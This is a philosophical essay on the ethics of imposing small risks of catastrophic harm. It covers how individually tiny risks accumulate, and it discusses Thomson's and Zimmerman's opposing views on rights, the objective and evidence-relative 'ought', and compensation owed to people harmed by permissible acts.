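# Imposing small risks of catastrophic harm: when permissible acts add up to a wrong, and what is owed to those harmed

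## What is it to impose a risk, and how do small risks add up?

The ethics of risk imposition deals with acts that might injure or kill other people but probably will not. People do such things every day. Making toast creates some chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, puts that chance in the order of one in billions. Driving is more dangerous. David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, describes a drive in the country, taken purely for pleasure, that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road.

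Few people think it wrong to make the toast or take the drive, and nobody asks the neighbours' permission first. But killing an innocent person is close to the worst thing anyone can do, and if enough people make enough toast, somebody's neighbour will die as a result. Philosophers disagree about how to reconcile the permission to impose such risks with the prohibition on killing. Much of the disagreement depends on what the words mean and on some elementary probability.

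### The basic terms

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) uses examples from smoking to distinguish several established senses of "risk". The word can mean an unwanted event, as when we say that lung cancer is a risk smokers run, or the cause of such events, as when we call smoking a health risk. It can also mean a probability, as when we say that the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50 per cent. Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is. If deaths are the measure, that product is the expected number of deaths. It is safest to use "risk" only for the probability and to speak separately of expected deaths, because one act can have a lower probability of causing harm than another but a higher expected number of deaths.

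A risk imposition is an act that raises the chance that someone else comes to harm. The Sunday drive is a risk imposition, but a solo climb that endangers only the climber is not. Smith notes that the risk imposed by making toast is only the chance of a death that results from making it, since a neighbour might die in a fire anyway. The size of the risk also does not depend on how safe the agent feels. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) distinguishes probabilities from people's estimates of them. A gambler who has not seen a six for some time, for example, may mistakenly think that one is due.

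In this debate, "harm" mostly means physical injury or death. It includes the broken arm of a walker who trips over a log that a landowner threw into the highway, but not another walker's mere dislike of the mess. A risk imposition is pure if no harm, fear or disruption follows from it. In Smith's example, A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber under the hammer is empty, and B sleeps on. Cases like this isolate the moral question, since B has nothing to complain of except the risk.

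Thomson, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, uses "claim" for a right that one person holds against another. X has a claim against Y that something be so exactly when Y has a duty toward X that Y discharges if and only if it is so. For example, a landowner normally has a claim against passers-by that they stay off the land. People sometimes ought to do something even though nobody has a claim against them that they do it. If Alfred needs a pencil to go on taking notes in a lecture and Bert could easily lend him one, Thomson thinks that Bert ought to lend it but that Alfred has no claim to it. So an act that imposes a risk could in principle be wrong even if nobody had a claim against it.

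To infringe a claim is to act against it, and to violate a claim is to infringe it without sufficient justification. In McCarthy's example, a person suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to stay alive, and the only person with a supply has plenty of it and is away on vacation. Taking the drug infringes the owner's claim but does not violate it. The owner still has a claim, because the patient afterwards owes the owner compensation, which would be hard to explain if the drug had been free for the taking.

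"Ought" has two senses, and the difference between them matters when people act on incomplete information. In the objective sense, what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, including facts that nobody could know, while in the evidence-relative sense it depends on the evidence available when acting. Thomson imagines a father who, after very careful thought, starves his feverish baby because he believes that this is how to treat a fever. The baby dies. The doctor tells him that it was not his fault, but that he ought to have given the baby aspirin dissolved in apple juice. The doctor is using "ought" objectively. If all the evidence available to the father had favoured starving the baby, then he did what he ought to have done in the evidence-relative sense. Thomson thinks there is no sense of "ought" in which that is true. She uses the word objectively throughout, and her account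 of harm depends on this choice.

The two senses also differ in cases of pure risk, but in the opposite way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), engineers send a single very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing unless they reinforce it. They don't reinforce it, and it holds. The entry uses the case against theories that judge a decision only by its actual result, since most people would still say that the engineers decided wrongly even though nothing bad happened.

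### Nozick's question and the problem of paralysis

Robert Nozick stated the central difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which starts from natural rights, the rights people have independently of any government. If inflicting a harm on someone for certain would violate their rights, how low must the probability of that harm be before imposing the risk no longer violates them?

One reply is to pick a single cutoff for every harm. That seems crude, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bruise matters much less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of death, and Nozick considers lowering the cutoff as the harm gets worse. In the neatest version of this proposal, an act violates the victim's rights if the probability of the harm multiplied by a measure of its size reaches some fixed value. If death counted as a million units and the fixed value were ten, imposing a risk of death of one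 in 100,000 or more would be a violation.

The natural candidate for the fixed value is the smallest harm that violates a person's rights when it is certain to happen. But Nozick points out that the natural-rights tradition recognises no such minimum, because in that tradition stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. He adds that anyone who tries to draw a line on a continuous scale of probabilities will find every position arbitrary except the two ends. A better theory might draw the line using something other than probability, or do without a line, but Nozick knew of no satisfactory theory of either kind.

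Putting the line at zero is at least not arbitrary. It gives each person a right that others not raise their chance of being harmed at all, and the consequence is what philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Virtually everything people do puts someone at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid virtually everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the example of a car: if A's right not to be killed by B extended to every act of B's that made A's death slightly more likely, B could not drive in the town where A lives. Asking permission would not help much, because every resident would then hold a veto over every driver. (Theories of consent and compensation try to do better than that.)

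The obvious alternative to appealing to rights here is to permit a risky act when its total benefits exceed its total harms. This test easily permits making toast and driving, but it ignores who bears the risk. The totals are the same whether the people in danger share the benefits or a factory's owner gets all the benefits and the families next door bear all the danger. Weighing totals can also favour concentrating danger on one person. Exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death carries 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 probability carries one. A rule that minimises expected deaths would therefore expose the single person to the 0.9 probability. Many people would think it fairer to share the danger, but the rule cannot take that into account.

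### How small risks accumulate

Accumulated risk is the probability that at least one harm results from a whole series of acts. Let p be the probability that any one act causes a death, and n the number of acts. One act passes off without a death with probability 1 − p. If the risks are independent, meaning that one death's occurring does not change the chance of another, the probability that all n acts pass off without a death is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Whatever probability remains is the accumulated risk:

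accumulated risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a million acts each carry a one-in-a-million risk of causing a death, the chance of no deaths is (1 − p)^n, or 36.8 per cent, so the accumulated risk is 63.2 per cent. The expected number of deaths, meaning the average over many repetitions of the whole series, is n times p, which is exactly one. In a single run, the chance of exactly one death is also about 36.8 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26.4 per cent.

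At first, small risks very nearly just add. If each act has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, a thousand acts carry a 0.1 per cent risk of at least one death, and a hundred thousand carry a 9.5 per cent risk. The risk passes one half at about 693,000 acts. It then levels off, because a probability cannot exceed one, reaching 95 per cent at three million acts and 99.995 per cent at ten million. The expected number of deaths keeps rising in proportion to the number of acts, to three at three million and ten at ten million.

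This is why the two measures can rank two acts differently. Imposing a 0.01 risk of death on each of a hundred people leads to more expected deaths than imposing a 0.9 risk on one person (1 against 0.9). But if the risks are independent, it is less likely to kill anyone (63.4 per cent against 90 per cent).

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, but often they are not. If three safety valves each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same fire or maintenance mistake may disable all three valves if they are in the same factory hall, and then one in a billion is far too low. Risks are correlated when the failures or harms tend to occur together.

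Correlation between risks can change the chance that someone dies without changing the expected number of deaths. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death from a single event that will kill all of them or none. The chance that at least one person dies is one in a million, whereas it would be 63.2 per cent if the risks were independent. The expected number of deaths is one either way, because it is the sum of the individual risks.

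Uncertainty about p also produces some correlation between acts. Hansson points out that exact probabilities are available only in textbook cases such as fair dice and coins; elsewhere, figures like "one in a million" simplify a less certain state of knowledge. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that a practice is perfectly safe and that it kills two people per million acts. Each act then carries a one-in-a-million risk. But because the acts are either all safe or all dangerous, a million of them have a 43.2 per cent chance of killing somebody, rather than the 63.2 per cent they would have if the risks were independent. Anyone who multiplies out a small risk over many acts needs to know how good the original estimate was, since any error in it recurs in every act.

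### Four structures

Small risks can add up in four ways that raise different moral questions. The table gives an example of each, and in every example, each act imposes a one-in-a-million risk on each person it affects.

| Structure | Example | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many acts by one agent | One driver passes the same house a million times | 63.2% | 0.632 |
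| One act spread over many people | One act puts a million people at independent risk | 63.2% | 1 |
| One act that could harm everyone together | One event kills all of a million people or none | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Small acts by many agents | A million drivers each pass a different person once | 63.2% | 1 |

*Many acts by one agent.* Nobody drives past a house a million times, but someone who took McCarthy's drive every Sunday for fifty years would make 2,600 trips, which together would give Jones about a 1 in 385 chance of being killed. Each trip seems as innocent as the one before. Because Jones can die only once, the expected number of deaths in the table is less than one.

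*One act spread over many people.* Smith discusses a case of McCarthy's in which a man must choose where to dump a toxic chemical. If he uses the pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he uses the river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. Each person downstream runs a thousandth of the neighbour's risk, but using the river is about 632 times as likely to harm somebody. The victims may also remain unknown. Hansson describes a thousand people whose exposure to a chemical raises the incidence of leukaemia among them from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen of them get the disease, but about ten of those would have had it anyway, and no one can find out which.

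Suppose a single act has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone exposed to it and otherwise harms nobody. By far the most likely outcome is that nobody is harmed. If a million people are exposed, the expected number of deaths is one. If the whole world population of roughly eight billion is exposed, the expected number is 8,000.

*Small acts by many agents.* Suppose making a slice of toast carried a one-in-a-billion risk of killing a neighbour. If ten million people made one slice each morning, there would be one expected death in a hundred days, though each person would have made only a hundred slices. Nozick discussed this problem in connection with fear. A single act may be too unlikely to cause harm to frighten anybody, while a large number of such acts is frightening. If different people perform them, no one person is responsible for the fear, and one act fewer would probably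 not reduce it. Nozick thought that this gave a reason to prohibit the acts taken together, but that banning every one would be needlessly strict, since some could go ahead without bad consequences. Someone then has to decide which acts to allow, and in a state of nature, where there is no government, no central body has the means or the authority to do it.

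## Can an act be permissible if it causes a harm that ought not to be caused?

The driver in McCarthy's example will almost certainly get home without hitting Jones. But if enough careful people drive often enough, a few of them will kill someone. It is not obvious how to judge those few, who drove exactly as the others did but caused a death.

Thomson's paper "Imposing Risks" discusses a case in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. As Michael Zimmerman reports in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Thomson claims that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. The paper dates from 1983 (MIT Philosophy, *Judith Thomson*, 2001), and she reprinted it in her 1986 collection *Rights, Restitution, and Risk*.

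Each claim is plausible on its own. A hot meal is no justification for killing somebody, and yet people light stoves every day without doing anything wrong. The trouble comes from putting the claims together:

1. Thomson ought not to have caused her neighbour's death.
2. By lighting the stove, she caused her neighbour's death.
3. If a person ought not to bring about an outcome, and doing a certain thing would bring it about, then the person ought not to do that thing.
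4. So Thomson ought not to have lit the stove.
5. It was permissible for Thomson to light the stove.

To call an act permissible, in Thomson's usage, is to deny that the agent ought not to do it, so (4) contradicts (5).

Denying (2) will not help, because an act can cause an accident even if the accident was very unlikely. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson imagines a device with a button that spins a roulette wheel and fires a bullet if the ball lands on 23. If she holds it to Smith's head, presses the button and the ball lands on 23, she has caused Smith's death, even though chance determined whether the device would fire.

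Rejecting (3), the bridging principle, would let both of Thomson's claims stand, but the result is peculiar. She could then use her permission to light the stove only by causing a death, which she ought not do. A permission normally leaves a person free to act or not act without doing wrong, and this one would not.

That leaves (1) and (5), and we must reject one of them unless "ought" changes its meaning between them. If (1) is about what she ought to have done given all the facts, and (5) is about what was permissible on the evidence she had, the contradiction disappears. But Thomson rejects this solution. Her later work suggests rejecting (5), whereas Zimmerman rejects (1).

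### The light switch

Thomson's later position comes from a case in *The Realm of Rights* that she calls "day's end". B comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. This evening, through coincidences that nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch causes a small lightning flash in the house next door, which badly burns A.

Thomson uses the case to test what she calls the Harm Thesis, that we have claims against others that they not cause us harm. B caused A harm, so if the thesis is true, B infringed a claim of A's by turning on a light in his own house. Thomson accepts this consequence, though many readers will take it as a reason to reject the thesis.

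Her reasoning relies on the Means Principle for Claims, which carries a claim over from an outcome to the act that produces it. If X has a claim against Y that Y not do some thing, and Y would do that thing by performing a certain act, then X also has a claim against Y that Y not perform the act. The second claim is at least as stringent as the first, meaning that infringing it requires at least as much justification. A has a claim that B not burn him, and B will burn him by flipping the switch, so A has a claim that B not flip the switch.

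The principle extends claims from ends to means, but not from means to ends. Suppose you hit Thomson with a log, and she falls against a lever that rings church bells. She has a claim that you not hit her, but it does not follow that she has a claim that you not ring the bells, since you could have pulled the lever yourself without wronging her.

The Means Principle is close to the bridging principle in the stove argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because infringing a claim is sometimes permissible. Thomson thinks B may flip the switch if doing so would save five lives and give A only a very minor burn, but not if the burn would seriously and permanently disable A. In Day's End, the burn is bad and B saves nobody, so nothing justifies the infringement. Thomson concludes that, just before B flipped the switch, it was true that he ought not flip it.

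### Infringing a claim without being at fault

Thomson gives several arguments against the view that a person infringes a claim only if he is at fault, which she calls the Requirement-of-Fault Thesis for Claim Infringement. Someone who makes the natural objection that B is not to blame is probably assuming this thesis.

Some of them use cases in which a person knowingly infringes a claim without being at fault. In one, a manufacturer has contracted to supply a hundred widgets to each of two companies and then, through no fault of its own, can produce only a hundred in time, so it will infringe a claim whatever it does. Such cases show that an agent can infringe a claim without being at fault. They do not show that an agent can do so in complete ignorance, because the manufacturer knows that it is letting a customer down, while B has no idea that he is about to burn anyone.

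In another of Thomson's arguments, which concerns ignorance, people who know about the coincidences tell B that he will violate a right of A's by flipping the switch if they inform him of what will happen, but not otherwise. Thomson finds this weird, and takes the weirdness as a sign that we ordinarily use both "ought" and "has a right" objectively. She also asks how A could have a claim that B not culpably burn him if A had no claim that B simply not burn him.

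Neither point is decisive. A test result can change what a doctor ought to prescribe, and nobody finds that strange, so a defender of the evidence-relative "ought" can say that new evidence likewise changes what B ought to do. The onlookers still have an excellent reason to warn B, because A is about to get hurt. And a claim against careless or deliberate burning need not depend on a broader claim against all burning, just as a claim that others not lie to us does not depend on a claim that they never say anything false.

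Thomson's view also implies that a great many people infringe claims. In her example, a neighbour asks "Hot enough for you?" on a blistering day, which so enrages Thomson that she shoots the mailman in the foot. Since she takes causation to be transitive, the neighbour caused the mailman's injury. On her view, the neighbour therefore ought not to have made the remark, other things being equal, and infringed a claim of the mailman's by making it.

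Three years earlier, in *Causality and Rights*, Thomson (1987) had begun by remarking that nobody believes that causing harm always infringes a right, because there are too many exceptions. In her example, A throws a brick at B, who is waiting for a bus. The brick hits C, a stranger walking towards the bus stop, and bounces off into B's eye. She argued that C's walking there caused B to lose the eye, but that C surely infringed no right of B's. An unrestricted Harm Thesis implies that C did infringe one. It is hard to believe that C wronged B by walking to the bus stop, and anyone who agrees will want to restrict the thesis.

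### Regret without fault

B will feel terrible about A's burn. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that people acutely regret harm they have caused even when they know they were not at fault, and that this regret is not irrational. We would think badly of B if he reacted like someone reading about the accident in a newspaper.

Thomson declines to argue for the Harm Thesis by explaining B's regret as the result of infringing a claim of A's, because people can feel such regret without having infringed a claim. Suppose a woman leaves her baby on Thomson's doorstep on a very cold night, and Thomson, who has gone to bed early and knows nothing about it, finds the baby dead in the morning. Like B, Thomson will lie awake at night, and she would seem callous if she did not. But she has infringed no claim of the baby's, because on her view nobody has a claim that others save them.

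Her own explanation is that the objective "ought" applies in both cases. B ought not to have flipped the switch, and she ought to have taken the baby in, whether or not they could have known it. Bloggs, who lives in a city across the river, also failed to save the baby, but it is not true that he ought to have saved it, and he feels only the mild regret of someone reading about it in a newspaper.

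This explanation fits all three people, but so does another. People may feel acute regret simply because they were so close to a disaster and could so easily have prevented it, even if they don't believe they did anything they ought not to have done. B's hand was on the switch, for example, and the baby was on Thomson's doorstep. A supporter of the evidence-relative "ought" can explain B's regret in this way and still accept that it is fitting.

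### Did Thomson change her mind about the stove?

In day's end, as in the stove case, someone does an ordinary thing at home and gravely harms a neighbour through no fault of their own. If B ought not flip the switch, it is hard to see how it could have been permissible for Thomson to light her stove. She cannot defend her earlier verdict that it was permissible by giving the word a second sense, because in 1990 she uses "permissible" objectively, just as she uses "ought". The Harm Thesis and the discussion of day's end therefore seem to commit her to saying that she ought not to have lit the stove.

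On the 1990 view, the person who lights the stove has a complete excuse but no permission. Thomson (1991) explains the difference in *Self-Defense*. If Peter killed Paul and has only an excuse, he acted wrongly, whereas if he had a permission, he did nothing wrong. An excuse can still be so complete that he is not at fault at all.

However, Thomson also thinks that probabilities affect what people may do. She imagines a case in which kicking A will very probably save B's life. She kicks A, but B dies anyway. It is natural to think that the kick was permissible, and she is inclined to agree, though she admits that she knows of no good argument for or against this view. If the kick was permissible, the probable benefit justified it even though there was no actual benefit.

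If a probable benefit can justify an act that turns out to do no good, perhaps a very low probability of harm can justify an act that turns out to kill. That depends on the kind of probability. Suppose the gas pipe was already cracked when Thomson reached for the stove. The probability of an explosion was then high, whatever she believed, and she ought not to have lit the stove. She treats a near miss the same way in a variant of day's end, where the lightning flash happens to miss the neighbour. If the coincidences were already in place, the man at the switch imposed a high risk and acted wrongly, although nobody could have known of the risk and the neighbour was unharmed.

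Suppose instead that nothing was wrong with the pipe, and that the explosion came from a truly random process, so that the actual probability of harm was one in a billion. If the kick was permissible because of its prospects, lighting the stove seems permissible for the same reason. Yet Thomson's stated reason for saying that B ought not flip the switch is that he was in fact going to burn A. If we judge the kick by its prospects and the switch by its result, we need to explain the difference. If we judge both by their prospects, we can keep the old verdict on the stove, but only when the accident was due to chance rather than hidden facts.

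Thomson returned to these questions in *Normativity* (2008). Discussing a game of Russian roulette, she remarks that, even if the world is deterministic, only God could have known the facts about the gun that ensured the barrel would stop at an empty chamber. If every fact counts, the player was never going to hurt anyone, and it is hard to say what was wrong with pulling the trigger. The wrongness is easy to explain if facts that no human being could know do not count. On that view, however, the coincidences in day's end would not count against B either, since nobody could have predicted them, and it would be permissible after all to flip the switch and light the stove. The roulette example does not by itself commit Thomson to that conclusion, but it gives some reason to doubt the verdict of 1990.

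### Zimmerman's answer

Thomson claims that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove, and that she ought not to have caused her neighbour's death. Zimmerman argues that these claims cannot both be true. He accepts the first and so rejects the second. In his view, the death was terrible, but she did not fail in any duty by causing it.

Clayton Littlejohn, in a critical notice of Zimmerman's 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty*, recounts that in 1996 Zimmerman was inclined to side with Thomson and G. E. Moore, who held that facts can affect what we ought to do even if we are blamelessly ignorant of them. Examples from Donald Regan later persuaded him otherwise. The 2008 book defends the Prospective View, on which a person ought to do whatever is "prospectively best", which is roughly the option with the best prospects once each possible result has been weighted by its probability and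 its probable value, given the evidence available to the agent.

To get from this view to rights, Zimmerman adds the Correlativity Thesis. One person has a right that another do something if and only if the other has an obligation to that person to do it. Applied to the stove, the argument is short. Nothing in the available evidence suggested that lighting the stove was dangerous, so Thomson had no obligation to leave it off. The neighbour therefore had no right that she leave it off, and she infringed no right by lighting it. Since she nevertheless caused harm, the Harm Thesis is false. (Zimmerman puts a right against the imposition of risks in its place.)

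Thomson and Zimmerman agree that one person's rights correspond to other people's obligations, but they reason from that link in opposite directions. Thomson starts from the neighbour's claim and infers that the agent ought not to act, whatever the agent knows. Zimmerman starts from what the agent can reasonably do and infers what claims the neighbour has. Critics can object that his view makes the neighbour's rights depend on the evidence available to the agent.

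They also depend on what makes evidence "available", which Zimmerman leaves vague. The review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his admission that he has little to say about it. The verdict on a gas accident could depend on whether a faint but noticeable smell was available to a cook who had a cold, or whether evidence counts as available if she could have got it from a gas detector that she could have bought for a few pounds but did not.

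The legal philosopher John Oberdiek proposes to judge whether a risk is permissible from the perspective of a reasonable person. Permissibility would then not depend entirely on the facts, as it does for Thomson, or on what the particular agent believes. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, finds this middle position persuasive but thinks Oberdiek has not made it precise enough. Oberdiek wants us to describe each risk in its gravest form, so that we could justify it to the people who might suffer. For coal miners, that means the dangers they face in the mine rather than the lower dangers of living in coal country. The reviewer asks what the rule amounts to beyond such examples, and the same question arises for the stove. A neighbour who sleeps against the kitchen wall runs a greater risk than the average resident of the building, and it is unclear how far a reasonable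 cook has to take that into account.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The best-known argument against the objective "ought" is a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991, in which a doctor must choose among three drugs for a patient. In one version, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from Zimmerman's book, the patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug would in fact be best, the doctor believes that another would be, and the evidence favours the third. What she ought to prescribe therefore depends on whether "ought" is tied to the facts, her beliefs or the evidence.

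An objectivist, who thinks that "ought" depends on all the facts, can explain that version easily enough. If the evidence was misleading, the doctor made an excusable mistake. Thomson could explain the stove case the same way.

Another version, to which Littlejohn assigns numbers, is much harder for the objectivist. Drug B will certainly cure the patient partially (+40). One of drugs A and C will cure the patient completely (+50) and the other will kill the patient (−100), but the doctor has no idea which is which. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the prospects are as follows.

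| Drug | If A cures and C kills | If C cures and A kills | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | −100 | −25 |
| B | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| C | −100 | +50 | −25 |

Nearly everyone thinks that the doctor should give drug B. Gambling on another drug would make sense only if she were more than 93 per cent sure that it was the cure. Yet she knows that B is not the best drug. If she ought to do what is in fact best, as objectivists hold, then in giving B she deliberately does what she knows she ought not do. Zimmerman thinks that a conscientious person would never do that. Nor can objectivists say that she made an excusable mistake, because she knew exactly what B would do.

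An objectivist might reply that she is playing safe. But giving B reduces only the risk of harm, not the risk of acting wrongly. On the objective view, giving B is certain to be wrong, while a guess between A and C has an even chance of being right. The objectivist therefore has to explain why a conscientious person should care more about avoiding harm than about doing what she ought.

Littlejohn's best reply is that the judgment in favour of B is conditional. An adviser who thinks a student should go to law school, but knows she will not apply, can recommend the best available philosophy programme without giving up the view that law would be better. The adviser means that she should take the philosophy programme *given that* she will not study law. Likewise, the doctor ought to give whichever drug will cure the patient, but given that she cannot find out which one that is, she ought to give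 B. Littlejohn notes that Zimmerman rejects this use of conditional obligation, and concedes that the objectivist still owes an account of how it works. The two cases also differ in an important way, because the student could go to law school but refuses to, whereas the doctor doesn't know which drug will cure the patient.

Littlejohn defends the objectivist better by arguing that Zimmerman's own view faces a similar problem. Suppose that drug B is again worth +40, that one of A and C is worth +80, and that the other is worth −200. A professor of statistics offers to tell the doctor which drug is the cure if she can solve a problem. Factories in Alphatown and Betaville supply 40 and 60 per cent of a stock of widgets, and 3 and 6 per cent of their widgets, respectively, are defective. The doctor must work out the probability that a defective widget came from Betaville. The professor will tell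 her the truth if she gets it right, and otherwise he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell the truth. She answers 75 per cent, and he says that drug A is the cure.

Her answer is correct. Defective widgets from Betaville make up 3.6 per cent of the stock and those from Alphatown 1.2 per cent, so three-quarters of the defective widgets come from Betaville. Her evidence, properly worked out, therefore establishes that A is the cure, and A is the prospectively best drug. But a doctor who is bad at arithmetic may doubt her answer. If q is her confidence in it, the expected value of giving A is 140q − 60, which exceeds the 40 from giving B only if she is more than about 71 per cent confident. If she is less confident than that, she has good reason to give B, though on Zimmerman's view she ought to give A.

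Zimmerman could reply that the agent's evidence includes evidence about how reliable she is at sums. Littlejohn answers that some people have little evidence of that kind, and that if mere confidence counts instead, an overconfident doctor may end up with an obligation to gamble. The difficulty seems to be general, because a person may be unsure of whatever determines what she ought to do, and will then need further guidance about how to act while unsure. This is a good reply to the charge that only the objective view has this problem, but it does not show that the objective view is true.

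The objective view's one real advantage in these cases is that it makes sense of advice. Suppose the doctor who has no clue which of A and C will kill is told by a colleague who does know that she should give A. The colleague seems to be right and to be disagreeing with the doctor, who has just decided that she should give B. If "ought" simply had two senses, they would be talking past each other. The colleague is also not just trying to produce a better result, because she would be just as correct to say this if she knew that the doctor would ignore her. Littlejohn thinks that Zimmerman owes an explanation of this and has not given one.

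Nobody advises Thomson before she lights the stove, so her case is in some ways more like that of the doctor who trusts misleading evidence. But anyone who lights a stove knows that doing so carries a very small chance of an accident, and that in a long enough series of lightings one will probably be fatal. On the objective reading, only the fatal one is impermissible, and no one can tell which it will be. On the evidence-relative reading, each can be permissible. To give people usable advice, an objectivist has to add that, given their ignorance, they may cook. The objectivist and Zimmerman then agree about what to do, but still disagree about whether the neighbour had a claim.

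### Permissible, with something owed

Perhaps Thomson was permitted to light the stove, infringed her neighbour's claim by doing so, and now owes something to the neighbour's family. This would preserve most of the appeal of Thomson's original views. McCarthy's patient, who takes someone else's drug to stay alive and then owes compensation, is in a similar position.

The stove case differs from that one because a hot meal is not worth a life, whereas the patient's life is worth far more than a small amount of a drug and so justifies the infringement. If lighting the stove was permissible, it can only be because the evidence gave so little reason to expect a death. Someone who takes this position must therefore hold that permissibility depends on the evidence while the neighbour's claim depends on the facts. Thomson and Zimmerman both reject that combination, because each ties a person's claims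 to what others ought to do in a single sense of "ought". The position is consistent, but defending it requires showing that a claim still matters even when it gives the agent no usable reason to act differently.

A claim against being harmed might matter after the harm is done. In Littlejohn's example, Mustard cooks dinner to welcome a new neighbour, Plum. He has good evidence that the mushrooms he picked are safe, but they are poisonous, and Plum becomes violently ill. Another neighbour, White, is just as ill from food poisoning unrelated to Mustard's dinner. Mustard has enough of a remedy for only one of them. Littlejohn thinks Mustard has a more stringent duty to help Plum, which would be puzzling if Mustard were only a bystander with a remedy. It looks like a duty to repair what he did, and Littlejohn takes this as support for the Harm Thesis.

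Zimmerman doubts that innocent agents like Mustard owe their victims reparation. He argues that White is as deserving as Plum, that Mustard may be as innocent as Plum, and that a fourth person who clearly should not have to make amends may be just as much at fault as Mustard. Littlejohn replies that the point about White proves too much. If Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose, White would be no less deserving, but Mustard would obviously owe more to Plum than to White.

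It seems right that Mustard should help Plum first. But the case supports less than Littlejohn suggests, because giving the remedy to Plum requires no more of Mustard than giving it to White. It shows that he should put Plum ahead of White, but not whether he should make a large sacrifice for her. It also doesn't establish that Plum had a claim against Mustard before dinner. His special duty might come simply from having caused her illness, just as regret can be fitting for someone who infringed no claim.

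Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, considers a case in which a computer glitch sends an email from your account giving me permission to do something. I reasonably rely on it, and you suffer a substantial loss. Three statements are plausible: that I wronged you, that anyone who infringes a claim must compensate the victim at least in part, and that an acceptable theory of rights cannot unfairly burden someone who acted as carefully as I did. They cannot all be true, so Spafford rejects the duty to compensate but still holds that I wronged you.

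Thomson reaches a similar conclusion about Day's End, where she thinks that B infringed A's claim but does not have to compensate A. Spafford observes that Thomson gives no principled reason for exempting blameless people from the general duty to compensate. However, neither of them treats these acts as permissible infringements that require compensation, because Thomson thinks B ought not to have flipped the switch, and Spafford thinks that acting on the false email was not permissible all things considered.

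The argument about unfairness is also weaker when the agent knowingly took a risk. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, compares B, the man at the light switch, with a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. Some philosophers hold that the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence because the driver chose an activity she knew could endanger others, while a neighbour has no such justification for killing B. Burri points out that the difference is hard to identify, since both would be surprised to learn that they were about to kill someone, and in both cases one can imagine how it might happen. Burri suggests that people may drive only if they observe certain duties of care, such as keeping the car in good repair, and that no comparable duties apply to flipping a switch.

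By that test a gas stove is closer to the car, since its owner has to maintain it and should not leave the gas on. Burri doubts that knowingly taking a permissible risk is enough to make the driver liable to be killed, and argues that such liability probably requires fault. But paying part of a victim's medical bills is a much smaller burden than being killed, and a person could owe it without having lost the right to life. The case for owing something is therefore strongest when the agent chose a recognisably risky activity for her own benefit, and weakest for someone like B, who had no reason to think he was doing anything risky.

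## Do people have a right not to be put at risk, and how small a risk does it cover?

In the stove case somebody died, and anyone who accepts the Harm Thesis can say which claim the death infringed. It is harder to identify an infringed claim when somebody plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person who is unhurt and never finds out. Yet almost everyone thinks the player did something seriously wrong, and most would say he wronged the sleeper.

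Smith points to several signs that the player infringed a right. No amount of pleasure could justify the game. The sleeper or a bystander could permissibly have used even extreme force to stop it, and the state could properly punish the player for it. Not all wrong acts have these features. McCarthy observes that people often ought not to be impolite, but that nobody may use force to prevent it.

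Perhaps the player infringed a right against the risk itself. The Risk Thesis gives each of us a claim not to be put at risk of harm by others, however small the risk. The High-Risk Thesis limits such claims to risks above some threshold. The Risk Thesis seems to forbid even everyday acts such as making toast, and the High-Risk Thesis needs a threshold that nobody has found. If being at risk were itself a kind of harm, we would need neither of these theses, because the Harm Thesis would cover the sleeper.

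### Is being at risk already a harm?

Thomson considers an argument that being put at risk is itself a harm. Many people would rather have a bruise for certain than run a small risk of death. If the bruise is a harm, the argument goes, then the risk, which they like even less, must be one too. She rejects the argument because preferring a minor harm to the risk of a major one does not make the risk a harm. We find nothing that has gone badly for the sleeper.

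Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, examines a more careful version. Suppose that an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and people are worse off when their desires are frustrated. Since most of us want not to be at risk, the player harms the sleeper by frustrating that desire. Bowen replies that we usually want this only because we don't want to get hurt. Someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski gains nothing from the snow if he doesn't ski. Likewise, a sleeper who wants to avoid risk only so that he won't get hurt loses nothing if he is put at risk but not hurt. A few people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, and perhaps the game does harm them, but it is also wrong to play it on people who don't have that desire.

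Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, gives a different explanation, on which imposing a risk limits the victim's autonomy. A hidden trap takes away the option of safely stepping where it lies, even if nobody ever steps there. A drunk driver similarly takes away options from a motorist in the next lane, who doesn't know that she would die if she turned the wheel slightly. This explanation has some appeal, since people can lose a freedom without noticing. In an example from John Locke, a man willingly stays in a room to talk to a friend, unaware that somebody has locked the door and he isn't free to leave.

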